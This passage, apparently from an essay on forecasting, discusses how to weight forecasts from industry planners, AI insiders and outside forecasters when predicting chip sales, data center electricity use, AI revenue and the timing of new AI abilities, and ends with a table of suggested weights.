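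Correcting a forecast for past errors is dangerous when the record is short. TSMC's 2023 forecast implied AI revenue of $6.3 billion in 2024, less than half of the actual $13.5 billion or so. In January 2025 it forecast that this revenue would double, to about $27 billion. Someone who corrected for the previous error would have raised that forecast to $58 billion, but the actual figure was $21–23 billion. It seems safer to correct for only part of a bias until it has lasted through both fast and slow growth.

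Estimates of the error sizes are just as unstable. With five outcomes, the standard error of an estimated s is roughly 30% of its value, so planners' 0.5 could easily be anything from 0.34 to 0.66, and insiders' 0.8 anything from 0.55 to 1.05. These ranges overlap, so planners might not be more accurate than insiders. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* identifies this instability as an important reason that weights based on accuracy and correlation tend to do poorly in practice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, found general agreement that simple averages are hard to beat.

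In the example, with a correlation of 0.6, an equal average has a typical error of 0.59 whichever group is more accurate. Giving planners 98% of the weight cuts the error to 0.50 if they are more accurate, but raises it to 0.79 if insiders are. Such a lopsided weight is worth using only if one is at least 70% sure which group is more accurate. There is little point in arguing over 60% or 70% because small differences in weight hardly matter, as *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) found more generally.

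### Weights by question

For chip sales over the next year or so, there are good reasons to be more than 70% sure. Factories limit sales, and planners know what their factories can make. By 2028 or 2029 many new factories should be open, and sales will depend more on demand, which insiders may understand better. Utilities' advantage is even clearer for forecasts of the next few months, because they can see what developers are building. For 2030, signed contracts are better evidence than requests, and estimates of worldwide electricity use help expose duplicate requests.

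Insiders know most about their own revenue in the next few quarters. When forecasting several years ahead, each company tends to expect to beat its rivals, so adding up their forecasts would give too high a total. Comparing that total with chip supply can show whether the computing power it requires could exist.

Insiders should also get most of the weight on what AI will be able to do within a year, though their dates may need to be moved back. In 2025, AI progressed at about 75% of the pace that *AI 2027* predicted. Jack Clark predicted in May 2026 that AI will be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028. If progress is again about 75% as fast as predicted, the date becomes late 2029. This correction may no longer apply if AI has sped up AI research since 2025.

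For later dates, averaging can mislead. If insiders expect an event in two years and outsiders expect it in 20, averaging the logs equally gives about six years, which both groups may consider unlikely. It is better to plan for both possibilities and watch for evidence that would distinguish them.

The weights below are judgments, not results of the formula.

| Question | Horizon | Planners | AI insiders | Outside forecasters and base rates |
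|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Up to 18 months | Most, after raising low guidance slightly | Little | Little |
| Chip sales | Two to four years | About half | Some | Some, mainly to widen the range |
| Data centers' electricity use | Up to a year | Nearly all | Almost none | Little |
| Data centers' electricity use | 2030 and later | Some, based on contracts rather than requests | Little | About half |
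| AI companies' revenue | Next few quarters | Little | Most | Little |
| AI companies' revenue | Three to five years | Little, except as a limit on computing power | Some | About half |
| Dates for new AI abilities | Within a year | Almost none | Most, with dates moved later | Some |
| Dates for new AI abilities | Three years or more | Almost none, except as a limit on computing power | About half | About half |
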